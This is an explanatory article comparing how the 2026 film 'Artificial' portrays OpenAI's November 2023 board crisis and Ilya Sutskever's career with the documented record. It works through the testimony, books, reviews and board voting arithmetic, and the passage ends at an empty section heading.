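# How the film "Artificial" portrays OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis, compared with the documented record

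## The film, the company and the evidence for a comparison

*Artificial* is a 2026 comedy drama about the AI company OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Luca Guadagnino, the Italian director of *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, made it from a script by Simon Rich, a humorist and former *Saturday Night Live* writer. Part of the film covers the five days in November 2023 in which OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. That dispute is unusually well documented because several participants later testified under oath in a lawsuit. There is less evidence about the film, which opens in US cinemas on 25 December 2026. The wider public so far knows it only through festival reviews, interviews and trailers.

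### OpenAI in November 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people at most intellectual work, benefits everyone. Building such systems takes more computing than donations would pay for, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed limit. The subsidiary sold the products and became famous for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and was by far the largest investor.

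The nonprofit's board governed the whole structure and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to the investors. Microsoft had no seat on it. In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace directors who fire a popular chief executive, but OpenAI's investors could only argue, threaten or offer people jobs elsewhere. The board had six members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at the company, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

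On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. Talks over the weekend failed to bring Altman back, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

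### The film and its route to the cinema

Andrew Garfield plays Altman and Yura Borisov plays Sutskever. Monica Barbaro is Murati, Cooper Hoffman is Brockman and Ike Barinholtz is Musk. Mark Rylance plays Geoffrey Hinton, the AI scientist who taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto.

People who have seen the film report that it covers much more than the week of the board crisis. *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke, 2026) says it begins in 2003, when a 17-year-old Sutskever barges into Hinton's classroom to ask for work. It then covers the sale of their start-up to Google, the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and the race to build a usable product. *'Artificial' Trailer* (Karlston, 2026) also describes a story spanning two decades. Advance notices had suggested a film about a single week. In August, *Andrew Garfield Admits He Didn't Love Playing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*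 (DeFrank, 2026) described it as a chronicle of the five-day saga, including the employee revolt and the scramble over control.

Because the film covers twenty years, it can give only part of its running time to the five days of the crisis and is likely to compress them, whatever its makers think about accuracy. It also follows Sutskever more than anyone else. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn't pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI's origins* places him at the heart of the film, and Yorke finds that its main perspective is his. In the real crisis, at least half a dozen people had a claim to be at the centre.

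The project became public in June 2025, about a year and a half after the events. Morris (2025) wrote in *Amazon's MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman* that nobody had yet signed a deal and that Garfield was the leading contender for the main part. Shooting began in San Francisco on 30 July 2025, moved to Turin and ended in October. According to the A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield and Sam Altman can't agree on whether they've met*, the filmmakers cast the film quickly and shot it in roughly two months so that OpenAI's own news would not overtake it.

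Amazon MGM Studios, which had approved the film and was its distributor, dropped it in June 2026, when it was nearly finished. Screen Daily reported that the decision came several months after the studio's parent company, Amazon, closed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Amazon MGM gave no reason. Guadagnino was reportedly shocked, because the studio had supported the film until then. Netflix, A24 and Focus Features turned it down, and the independent distributor Neon bought the worldwide rights at the end of June.

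The timing and the film's unfriendly view of Altman give some reason to suspect that Amazon was protecting its investment, and The A.V. Club's reviewer comes close to saying so. Altman denies any involvement. *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation* (Stern, 2026) quotes a *Vanity Fair* interview in which he was asked whether he or anyone acting for him had spoken to Amazon about the film. He answered, "I did not, and I don't know of anyone else who did." Amazon could still have acted without a request from anyone. Even if Amazon did want to be rid of the film, that would not be evidence that the film is true.

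The film had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and screened at the London Film Festival on 11 October. It opens only in selected US cinemas on Christmas Day. A wider release should follow in January, according to *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Claim That They Met While Filming 'Artificial'* (Stern, 2026).

### What the makers say about their method

*Andrew Garfield didn't contact Sam Altman ahead of portrayal in Artificial*, a news item that draws on an interview with *Variety*, reports that Garfield worked from public interviews and reporting instead of consulting Altman. He described his part as "a version of the character" that he found in Rich's script, so he claims only to interpret a written role. He could learn from public interviews how Altman walks and talks, but very little about how Altman behaved in private in November 2023.

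Altman has praised the walk. About the rest, he told *Vanity Fair*, "I don't think they're going for accuracy," and added that the filmmakers were trying to make a good movie. He is an interested party and was talking about a trailer, so his prediction carries little weight as a judgement on the finished film.

Altman and Garfield disagree about whether they have seen each other. Both accept that the crew filmed outside Altman's home. Altman says he went out for coffee one morning and found cameras in the street and a man dressed exactly like him, with the same backpack, and that the two of them waved. Garfield replied at the New York premiere that if this happened, "I must have blacked out." In November he told *GQ* that he had never interacted with Altman and that the crew had believed Altman was away that day. He also denied having a body double, according to The Express Tribune's *Andrew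 Garfield denies meeting Sam Altman during 'Artificial' filming despite CEO's claims* (2026). An OpenAI representative answered that Altman was at home and did wave.

Garfield went further on 19 November, telling *Vanity Fair* that he had watched for Altman throughout the shoot, checking the windows of the house and of every car with tinted glass. Barbaro supported him in the same interview, but she cited Altman's character ("that feels textbook to me") rather than anything she had seen. Garfield guesses that Altman mistook someone else for him, in which case both men may be sincere.

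The wave doesn't affect the film's accuracy, but two eyewitnesses who were on the same street, with a film crew present, flatly contradicted each other about it a little over a year later. Most of what people want to know about November 2023 happened in private, between people with far more at stake, and some accounts of it rely on even older memories.

### Which evidence counts for most

The first sources are documents that the participants published within hours or days of the events. They include the board's announcement of 17 November, Altman's and Brockman's posts in response, the employees' letter and the announcement of Altman's return. These documents show who did what and when, but they are poor evidence of motives, because each served a purpose in a dispute that was still going on and the board's announcement made one general charge without giving an example.

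This first rank also includes some papers that were private in 2023, chiefly the memos about Altman's conduct that Sutskever compiled for the independent directors that autumn. They show what Sutskever believed, or wanted the directors to believe, before anyone knew how the crisis would end, but they do not prove that the accusations in them were true.

Sworn testimony comes next. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, arguing that the company had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pre-trial deposition on 1 October 2025, and the trial followed in 2026. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and opposing lawyers can confront him with documents, so testimony is strong evidence of what the witness did, saw and wrote. It is weaker evidence of what other people did, because a witness can honestly swear to something he only heard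 from a colleague. Some of what Sutskever told the directors about Altman was secondhand in this way. Witnesses were also recalling events from about two years earlier or more, and may have misremembered them. The lawyers were trying to win or defeat Musk's claims, to which the dismissal was a side matter, so they had no reason to ask everything a historian would.

The *New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman in April 2026. Unlike the court, its reporters could approach anyone they liked and compare the accounts with each other and with internal documents. Their quotations from documents and named people are nearly as good as evidence from the sources themselves. When the reporters rely on anonymous sources, readers have to trust the magazine's checking, because they cannot judge what those sources stood to gain.

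The last sources are two books from May 2025, *The Optimist* by Keach Hagey and *Empire of AI* by Karen Hao. Both reconstruct the crisis scene by scene, largely from interviews. Altman spoke to Hagey, while OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao, so the books' biases differ. They are the best guide to the order of events inside the company and to conversations that left no written record. They are least reliable on exact wording. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same unnamed person may have talked to both authors. They rank below the testimony mainly because they came out before it, and a participant's sworn account of his own acts should correct them where they differ.

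The law firm WilmerHale's inquiry into the dismissal fits none of these ranks. It ended in March 2024, and OpenAI published only a summary, without the underlying interviews and documents. The summary therefore shows what OpenAI chose to announce about the findings.

The timing of this evidence affects how harshly to judge the film. Rich had a script by June 2025, within weeks of the two books. Filming ended in October 2025, the month of Sutskever's deposition, which the public could not read until November. The trial and the *New Yorker* investigation came during the editing or later, when a director can still change a caption or re-record a line but can hardly restage a scene. Where the film departs from the 2026 evidence, Rich may have made a reasonable guess that later evidence contradicted, so it would be unfair to call every such departure dramatic licence.

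### Which label a scene gets

Evidence about the film needs the same care as evidence about the events. A trailer shows that the filmmakers shot a scene, but not where it falls in the story or whether the finished film treats it as a joke. A review relies on one critic's memory of one screening.

The sale of Hinton and Sutskever's start-up to Google, early in the film, is a small example of how far that can go wrong. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) gives the price as $44 million, while Yorke gives it as $20 million. The real price was $44 million. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Hinton auctioned the company, DNNresearch, to rival technology firms by email in December 2012 and stopped the bidding at that sum.

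We can't tell from the reviews which price the film gives. Yorke may have misheard it, but the critic who reported $44 million may have looked the number up afterwards. Both figures could also be in the film, since the real bids passed $20 million on their way up. Yorke's review alone is therefore not enough to show that Rich got the price wrong.

Reviewers' overall verdicts differ in the same way. A *Hollywood Reporter* article, quoted in mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026), calls the film "notably faithful, at times dutifully chronological." ScreenAnarchy's reviewer thinks it takes place in its own version of reality, where everything is simpler and the morals are closer to black and white. Both can be right, because a script can put events in their proper order and still oversimplify the people in them. The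 *Hollywood Reporter* also finds Garfield's Altman cartoonish at times. A general verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is therefore of little use, so each person, motive and scene needs its own label.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Matches | The film shows the act or event substantially as the record has it, even if Rich wrote the dialogue |
| Compressed | The film shortens or merges real events or people |
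| Reassigned | The film gives a real act or saying to a different person |
| Invented | The record offers no counterpart for the scene, line or person |
| Left out | The record contains it, and someone who has seen the film says that it is absent |
| Cannot yet be told | Accounts of the film are too thin or contradict each other, or the record itself is unsettled |

The trailer shows Altman entering a bunker with firearms on the walls. The real Altman says that no such bunker exists, though he admits to a "survivalist mindset" and to owning a ranch that can run off the grid. In 2016 he told the *New Yorker* that he kept guns and gas masks in case of a catastrophe. If he is right about the bunker, Guadagnino and Rich invented the room but not his survivalist mindset, so the scene is only partly invented.

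"Left out" is just as easy to misuse, because reviews don't mention everything in a film. DNNresearch had a third founder, Alex Krizhevsky, but both reviewers describe the sale as if only Hinton and Sutskever had been involved. Krizhevsky may be missing from the film, or his part may be too small for either critic to mention. Until someone who has seen the film says that he is absent, his case belongs under "cannot yet be told." So does the Google executive played by Chris O'Dowd, whom Yorke identifies only as John. He may be a real person under his first name, a composite of several people, or an invented character.

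## Who took the decision: the directors and Mira Murati

Reviewers mostly describe Altman's dismissal in *Artificial* as a break between him and his friend Sutskever. In the documented record, four directors made the decision together. Mira Murati, who had no vote, supplied much of their evidence and helped reverse the decision a few days later.

### How four people could remove Altman

OpenAI's bylaws, which date from January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board also chose the chief executive. Altman was both a director and chief executive, and he lost both positions on the same day. Brockman lost his board seat and the chairmanship too, although the directors wanted him to stay on as president.

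The number of votes needed for a majority depended on the size of the board, which shrank from nine directors at the start of 2023 to six by November. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March because his other AI investments created conflicts of interest. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, left later that month. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in the summer, when he was running for president.

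| Point in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Were the four who later dismissed Altman enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 5 | No |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | No |
| After Zilis left | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | Yes |

The first two departures gave the four directors who dismissed Altman a majority, so they could have done it at any time from the end of March, although accounts of the crisis often treat all three departures as necessary. Hurd, the third to leave, might have voted for Altman if he had stayed, but Altman would still have lost by four votes to three.

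The empty seats still mattered, because the remaining directors could not agree on whom to appoint. Filling two of the three would have brought the board back to eight members, with five votes needed for a majority. Anyone who wanted Altman out therefore had a reason to act before the board grew again. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

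The three independent directors were half of the six-member board, so they needed a vote from one of the three employees on it to form a majority. Altman would not vote for his own dismissal and Brockman was his close ally, which left Sutskever. The vote would have failed if Sutskever or any of the three independent directors had refused.

The directors had four votes, so they would have won even if Altman had been in the room. Toner explained in a podcast interview in May 2024 why they gave him no notice. She said they expected him to do everything in his power to stop them as soon as he suspected anything, and they thought they might never get as far as a vote. The rule about written consent protected them against lobbying, which could have lost them a vote they needed.

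### The four who voted

Sutskever took the case against Altman to the other three. He doubted Altman's honesty, and as chief scientist he saw Altman at work far more often than they did. According to Hagey's *The Optimist*, he approached Toner early in October 2023 but was too cautious to tell her outright what he wanted. He suggested that she talk to Murati.

Helen Toner, an Australian specialist in AI policy, had joined the board in 2021. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Earlier she had worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI money, and had studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Late in October 2023, some weeks after Sutskever approached her, she and Altman clashed over a paper she had co-written. She has since done more than any of the others to explain the decision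 in public.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had worked in robotics and run a company that built 3D models of cities, had been a director since 2018. Accounts of the deliberations contain less about her than about the other directors. In May 2024 she and Toner defended the dismissal in an article for *The Economist*.

Adam D'Angelo also joined the board in 2018. He had been an early chief technology officer of Facebook and then co-founded Quora, a question-and-answer site that had its own chatbot business by 2023. Sutskever testified that the independent directors asked him to put his evidence in writing, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo.

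The three had their own doubts about Altman, and they asked for documents and questioned Murati themselves rather than simply taking Sutskever's word. They weren't even sure they could trust him. Hagey reports that after the four voted on a video call on Thursday 16 November, the independent directors told Sutskever they had worried he might be a spy sent to test their loyalty.

In his deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, which was partly a criticism of himself, since he was a member. The charge of inexperience is a little unfair to D'Angelo, who had run a company for more than a decade. But none of the four directors seems to have prepared for how hundreds of employees and a very large investor would react the next day, and they had relied heavily on Murati for a calm handover.

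### What Murati did

Murati trained as a mechanical engineer and worked at Tesla before she joined OpenAI in 2018. She became chief technology officer in May 2022 and oversaw the work on ChatGPT, but she was never a director.

Much of the evidence against Altman came from Murati. Sutskever testified that she had given him most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo about Altman. He also relied on her for stories about how Altman had treated other people, and admitted that he had believed her without checking with the people concerned. She also answered the independent directors' questions about Altman.

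Murati's public account is narrower. In March 2024, after *The New York Times* reported that she had raised concerns about Altman, she sent the staff a note and posted it online. She wrote that she had never approached the board, and that when individual directors came to her, she told them only what Altman already knew. She also said she had fought the board's actions and still found them perplexing.

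Most of this fits Hagey's account, in which the directors sought her out. But the note doesn't mention the screenshots, and Sutskever, who received them, was himself a director. Murati could reply that giving material to a colleague is different from reporting the chief executive to the board. Whether that distinction holds here depends on what she thought Sutskever would do with the material, which the public record does not clearly show.

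Murati took no part in the decision. According to Hagey, she was at a conference on the Thursday evening when the four directors called. They told her they would dismiss Altman the next day and asked her to run the company in the meantime. She agreed. They refused to give their reasons when she asked. She also asked whether they had told Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and they had not.

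The directors had counted on Murati, the interim chief executive, to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent replacement. Instead, within hours of the announcement, she was among the senior executives demanding that the board explain itself or resign. Hagey reports that the directors felt they could not explain fully without exposing her as the source of some of their most detailed evidence.

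By Sunday 19 November, Murati was working openly for Altman's return. She planned to rehire him and Brockman, and discussed this with D'Angelo. Together with Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, she pressed for a new board. In text messages shown at the 2026 trial, she told Altman that the talks were going very badly. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, so she had run OpenAI for less than three days. On Monday she signed the employees' letter, and when Altman came back she returned to her old job. She left OpenAI in September 2024 and now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

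Murati may also have been under pressure. The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that during the crisis Altman told her his allies were looking for damaging information about her and the others who had moved against him. Altman says he does not remember this. If he told her this, she had a personal reason to want the dispute to end quickly, but that does not show it was why she changed sides.

In a video deposition played at the trial in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her something untrue about whether a new model needed an internal safety review, and that he said different things to different people. She described her complaints as being about management, saying she had wanted him to lead clearly and to stop undermining her. She also testified that after Altman's dismissal she feared the company would fall apart.

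Murati's conduct can be read as a betrayal of the directors. She gave them their case against Altman, accepted the job they offered, and then joined the people who wanted them gone, without telling the staff about her own part. The kinder reading is that she wanted Altman to behave better but never asked the board to dismiss him, and that when it did so without consulting her, she tried to stop the company from collapsing. Her testimony supports this reading, as does the Thursday telephone call, which shows how little the directors had told her. But this reading doesn't fully explain her silence over the weekend, because even if she didn't know which of her complaints had influenced the directors, she knew she had made some.

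### The directors on screen

It is not yet clear who plays Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo, or whether the film names them. CGiii's pre-premiere listing, *Artificial*, gives the roles of Garfield, Borisov, Barbaro, Rylance and Barinholtz, and lists Phil Flock as Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. It also lists Jason Schwartzman, Billie Lourd, Zosia Mamet, Cooper Koch, Thaddea Graham and Angus Imrie, but doesn't give their roles.

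The festival reviews identify one of the six. Bautista (2026), in *Reviews*, names Schwartzman's character as Zeke, a disillusioned PhD who warns Sutskever that governments and companies will use AI to control people, or that AI will end up as humanity's master. Nobody named Zeke sat on OpenAI's board, and he seems to be there to argue against Sutskever's optimism. So Schwartzman, the best-known of the actors whose roles were unidentified, does not appear to be playing D'Angelo.

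Lourd, Mamet and Graham could each be playing Toner or McCauley, and Koch or Imrie could be playing D'Angelo, but this is a guess based only on the actors' sex. Any of the five could instead be playing an OpenAI or Google employee, an investor or a friend of Altman.

The billing doesn't help much either. Mann's review from the London festival, *Artificial* (2026), lists Imrie among the eight stars but omits Lourd, Mamet, Graham and Koch. It also omits Cooper Hoffman, whose Brockman can hardly be a minor figure, so a missing name doesn't indicate a small part. Imrie's inclusion does suggest that he has a substantial one. Yorke says that Will Angus plays Dario Amodei, the researcher who left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic. A critic could confuse Will Angus with Angus Imrie, since both are in the cast, so even that identification would be safer with a second source.

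The board appears in the film. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, calls the central incident the board's attempt to oust Altman and describes a "climactic showdown with Sutskever and OpenAI's board," so the film does not show Sutskever dismissing Altman alone. Yet Cheshire names no director except Sutskever. Bautista mentions Nadella, Amodei and Zeke, who sounds fictional. If Toner and the other directors had memorable scenes, critics would probably have named them too, but critics also avoid giving away endings, and the directors' scenes would mostly fall near the end.

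For now, the film's treatment of the three directors is labeled "cannot yet be told." If the film merges them into an anonymous group, the label should change to "compressed." Rich could not defend that choice by saying the evidence emerged too late, because the names and jobs of all the directors were public on the first day of the crisis, and both 2025 books describe their deliberations.

### Whether the decision becomes Sutskever's

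Several descriptions of the film present Sutskever as the one who acts. The A.V. Club describes him as being in the awkward position of "standing up to his loudest supporter." In Bautista's summary, Sutskever's misgivings about OpenAI's pursuit of profit lead to Altman's dismissal, and Altman then regains control.

The film is reasonably accurate, at least about who began the effort to remove Altman. Sutskever approached three other directors, wrote the memos and supplied the fourth vote, so he is a better choice than most for a film's central character. He also told Altman he was being dismissed, so even a scene in which only Sutskever speaks during the dismissal would be close to the record.

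The decision to dismiss Altman was not Sutskever's alone to make. The best evidence is what happened after he regretted it. On Monday 20 November he apologised in public and signed the letter calling for the board to resign, but Altman did not get his job back that day. If Sutskever had dismissed Altman on his own authority, he could have reversed the dismissal when he changed his mind. But four directors remained once Altman and Brockman were off the board, and the three independent directors had a majority without Sutskever. Nobody could reinstate Altman until at least two of them agreed.

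The finished film will have kept the collective decision if the other three directors hold out when Sutskever changes sides, however little they speak. If his remorse is enough to bring Altman back, then Rich has given him the power of the whole board, and the right label is "reassigned." Cheshire's account doesn't settle which happens, but it describes Altman overthrowing his opponents, in the plural, after a fast campaign, which sounds more like a struggle with a group than a reconciliation with a friend.

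Some descriptions of the film also misleadingly make Altman's dismissal sound like a seizure of power. CGiii's synopsis says that the board "gained control of the company and removed him," and Bautista's phrase about Altman regaining control gives the same impression. The board had controlled the company from the beginning, and its bylaws plainly gave it the power to dismiss him. Some employees also saw the dismissal as a seizure of power at the time, and Sutskever had to deny at a staff meeting that day that it was a hostile takeover. If characters in the film call it a coup, they are speaking as many real people did. That would be a mistake only if the film never lets the audience know that the directors were entitled to remove him.

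### Barbaro's Murati and the real one

More is known about the film's portrayal of Murati, though much of it concerns her manner. Yorke calls Barbaro's Murati sceptical and counts her, with Hinton, as a voice of reason. Adams (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, describes the "school-yard titters and bashful blushes" her arrival sets off among the men and sees them as part of the film's joke about an office of overgrown boys. Mann praises Barbaro's performance.

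Bautista mentions "the hiring of CTO Mira Murati," but OpenAI hired her as a vice president in 2018 and made her chief technology officer four years later. The film may merge the two steps, or Bautista may only have used the title readers know her by.

Her scepticism has a firmer basis. The real Murati doubted Altman seriously enough to hand over screenshots, and she repeated her doubts under oath. But she was in charge of the work on ChatGPT, and her main objection was to the way Altman managed people. Even her testimony about the safety review was largely about whether he had told her the truth. Hinton's worries in the film concern the technology. Bautista says that Hinton turns down an offer from the Chinese company Baidu for fear that it would use his research in weapons. If Barbaro's Murati spends the film warning against AI itself, Rich has given her an argument that was not the real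 Murati's. Yorke's phrase is too general to show whether he does.

Yorke also says that the other characters, including Murati, are slowly swallowed by the conflict that sets Sutskever and Hinton against Altman and Musk. That would be a poor description of the real Murati, because few people did more to shape the five days in November 2023. Sutskever's memo would have been much thinner without her material, and the directors might have kept enough of the staff to survive the weekend with her support.

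Nothing reported so far shows whether the film includes her screenshots, her time as interim chief executive or her work for Altman's return. Leaving out any of these would change the character considerably. She would come across as a whistleblower if the film showed only the screenshots, or as a loyal deputy if it showed only her actions that weekend. Including both would also help the script explain the board's strange silence, since the board's best witness was by then supporting Altman. Rich could have known all this before filming. *The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that she had raised concerns, and by May 2025 Hagey's book had described both the screenshots and her conduct that weekend. Sutskever's testimony about the screenshots came too late for the shoot, but it mostly confirmed and added detail to what had already been published.

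Altman seems to be the only participant in the crisis who has commented publicly on the film so far. He doubts its accuracy, but he was not present when the four directors (Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever) deliberated or when they phoned Murati on the Thursday evening. He therefore cannot correct any scene of these events from first-hand knowledge, as the directors and Murati could.

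## Ilya Sutskever as the central character

Critics disagree about how good *Artificial* is, but they agree that Sutskever is its central character. *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) calls him the beating heart of a cold and sinister film, and eventually its hero. This focus was apparently planned well before the premiere. In May, *Explosive OpenAI film features 'unsympathetic' portrayal of Sam Altman* (Siegel, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Borisov, who plays Sutskever, was the real star. One source who knew the shooting script said that Sutskever "got most screwed."

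Together, the reviews outline the film's plot as follows. At 17, Sutskever forces his way into Geoffrey Hinton's office and corrects the professor's work. Both end up at Google, where nobody shares Sutskever's urgency. Altman and Musk court him, and he leaves to help found OpenAI. Altman becomes his friend and most vocal supporter but also uses him, which Sutskever is slow to see. By the time he does, the technology has begun to frighten him, and he turns against Altman.

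The early steps are close to the record. The friendship and the late awakening are much less so.

### Toronto and Google

In Adams's account, the young Sutskever barely says hello before erasing Hinton's calculations from the chalkboard to make room for his own. In Yorke's, Hinton sends Sutskever away, but he bursts back in moments later to show on the board what Hinton has overlooked.

Cade Metz tells a similar story in *Genius Makers*. Sutskever knocked on Hinton's door and asked to join his laboratory. Hinton suggested making an appointment, and Sutskever asked, "How about now?" Hinton gave him a paper on backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust a neural network's connections to reduce its errors. A few days later Sutskever came back and said he didn't understand it. Hinton was disappointed, since the paper needed only basic calculus. But Sutskever had followed the calculus.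 He didn't understand why Hinton didn't pass the results to a better optimisation procedure, an idea that had taken Hinton years to reach.

The intrusion, the bad first impression and the student's correction all happened. The film condenses days into moments and seems to have added the chalkboard, so "compressed" is the right label. The age it gives Sutskever is also right, or nearly right, since he was born in 1986 and was 16 or 17 in 2003. He had recently moved to Canada from Jerusalem, where he grew up after his family left the Soviet Union. Bogen notes that the film mentions Israel only in passing.

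The A.V. Club says that the film's Sutskever feels underappreciated at Google. The real Sutskever had little reason to feel that way. He worked there with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, a method for turning one string of words into another. The method greatly improved machine translation, and Google fought hard to keep him. He may still have felt underappreciated, so the film isn't necessarily wrong.

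### Who hired him away from Google

Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). But *The New York Times* found in OpenAI's tax filings that the nonprofit paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016. He told the paper at the time that he had refused offers worth several times as much, which is consistent with his later testimony. A film can fairly use this to portray him as an idealist, because he gave up most of the money on offer to join a laboratory that had no product and might well have failed.

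Altman, Musk and Brockman each have some claim to have recruited Sutskever. Altman approached him first, inviting him to a dinner at a Menlo Park hotel in the summer of 2015 that Musk and Brockman also attended. Steven Levy reported in *WIRED* in September 2023 that Sutskever then wrote Altman an email offering to lead the project, but left it in his drafts folder. Altman got back in touch anyway, and Google spent months making counteroffers. Musk has said that he was instrumental in hiring Sutskever, that Sutskever changed his mind several times, and that the recruitment ended Musk's friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Brockman was assembling the rest of the team and became Sutskever's closest colleague.

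In the film, an enthusiastic Altman and a sceptical Musk court Sutskever. The portrayal of Altman is accurate. Musk's scepticism is harder to judge because it isn't clear what he doubts. If he doubts Sutskever, the film contradicts the real Musk, who has called this hire the linchpin of OpenAI's success. If he doubts that anyone can catch Google, the film fits the record better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that Google then had all the money, all the computers and all the talent. According to Wang, Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead.

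Both men therefore needed Sutskever badly, and the film has a sound basis for showing that Altman wanted something from him from the first day. But employers routinely want scientists for their talent, and that alone is not exploitation.

### The friendship with Altman

Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, finds the conflict between the two men far more interesting than the corporate dispute because of their friendship and trust. Guadagnino shows this closeness physically. The A.V. Club describes the camera closing in on Altman's hand as he embraces the misfit and welcomes him into the group. Yorke calls Altman a "faux bestie," so at least one critic thinks the affection is one-sided.

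There is little evidence that Altman and Sutskever were close friends in real life. Altman called Sutskever "a dear friend" when Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, but such phrases are common in farewell announcements. Sutskever's friendship with Brockman is better documented. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Brockman said that the two were "joined at the hip" until Altman's dismissal. In 2019, Sutskever officiated at Brockman's wedding, which took place in OpenAI's office.

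No review describes anything like this between Borisov and Cooper Hoffman, who plays Brockman. If the film gives Altman the closeness that Brockman had, it would make the drama stronger, since a story of betrayal works best when the two sides were friends. It would also make Sutskever easier to sympathise with, because an innocent standing up to a manipulator is much more comfortable to watch than what Sutskever did to Brockman. He had conducted Brockman's wedding, yet he sent the independent directors a memo criticising him and then, in November 2023, voted to remove him as chairman.

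Sutskever's late awakening fits the record worst. Adams calls him the "absolute last person to notice" what sort of people he has tied himself to. The real Sutskever had doubts by September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and he wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned Musk that the proposed terms could let one man use AGI to become a dictator. He told Altman, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," and asked whether AGI was really Altman's main motivation.

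Musk's lawsuit made that email public in November 2024, months before news of the film broke, so Rich could have read it. He could have written Sutskever as someone who saw the problem early and then worked beside Altman for six more years. Audiences would find that character harder to pity, because he would have to explain why he stayed.

### "Feel the AGI"

In one scene, the film greatly changes the meaning of a real act by attributing it to Altman instead of the person who did it. Adams reports that Altman, "around campfires and keggers," gets the entire company to chant "Feel the AGI!" Adams sees this as part of a slow campaign in which Altman turns his staff into a cult.

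The chant is real, but Sutskever led it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described it in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, published in *The Atlantic* on 19 November 2023, during the crisis. Employees who had worked with Sutskever told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He constantly repeated "Feel the AGI", and he led the staff in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, in a San Francisco science museum. Employees liked the phrase enough to make an emoji of it for their internal chat.

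The label is therefore "reassigned," if Adams is right about who leads the chant on screen. No other critic seems to have described it, and a viewer could easily mistake the loudest voice in a noisy party scene for the one that started the chant. Altman did use the phrase later, writing in February 2025 that testers of a new model, GPT-4.5, were having a "feel the AGI" moment. Anyone who had followed OpenAI only since the crisis might think the slogan was his.

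The campfire may also be based on something Sutskever did. Hao and Warzel report that he commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI whose goals conflicted with human ones, and burned it at a retreat for the company's leaders. By putting the chant beside a fire, the film may have combined the party with the burning and attributed both to Altman.

The change turns the film's Altman into a preacher. He stirs up a faith that, as Adams sees it, he doesn't share, because he considers himself "the only singularity that matters." In reality someone else did the preaching on this occasion, though plenty of evidence shows that Altman could persuade people.

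The change distorts Sutskever's role more. He led the real chant, supplied much of the fervour himself, and meant it. Without the chant he becomes a follower, and his later alarm looks like recovery from another man's influence. In reality, the chanting and the alarm both came from his belief that AGI was close. Someone who expects a machine as able as a person within a few years has reason to celebrate and to be terrified, and Sutskever had both reactions within months.

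The film may also have borrowed from Sutskever when it gave Altman a bunker. Fortune (2025), drawing on Hao's book, reports that Sutskever talked of building a bunker for OpenAI's scientists before the company released AGI. However, Altman's own remarks about guns and gas masks are enough to explain the film's choice. Still, if Borisov's character never mentions a bunker, the film has twice left out how strange Sutskever could be, which makes him seem the more sensible of the two men.

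### From enthusiasm to alarm

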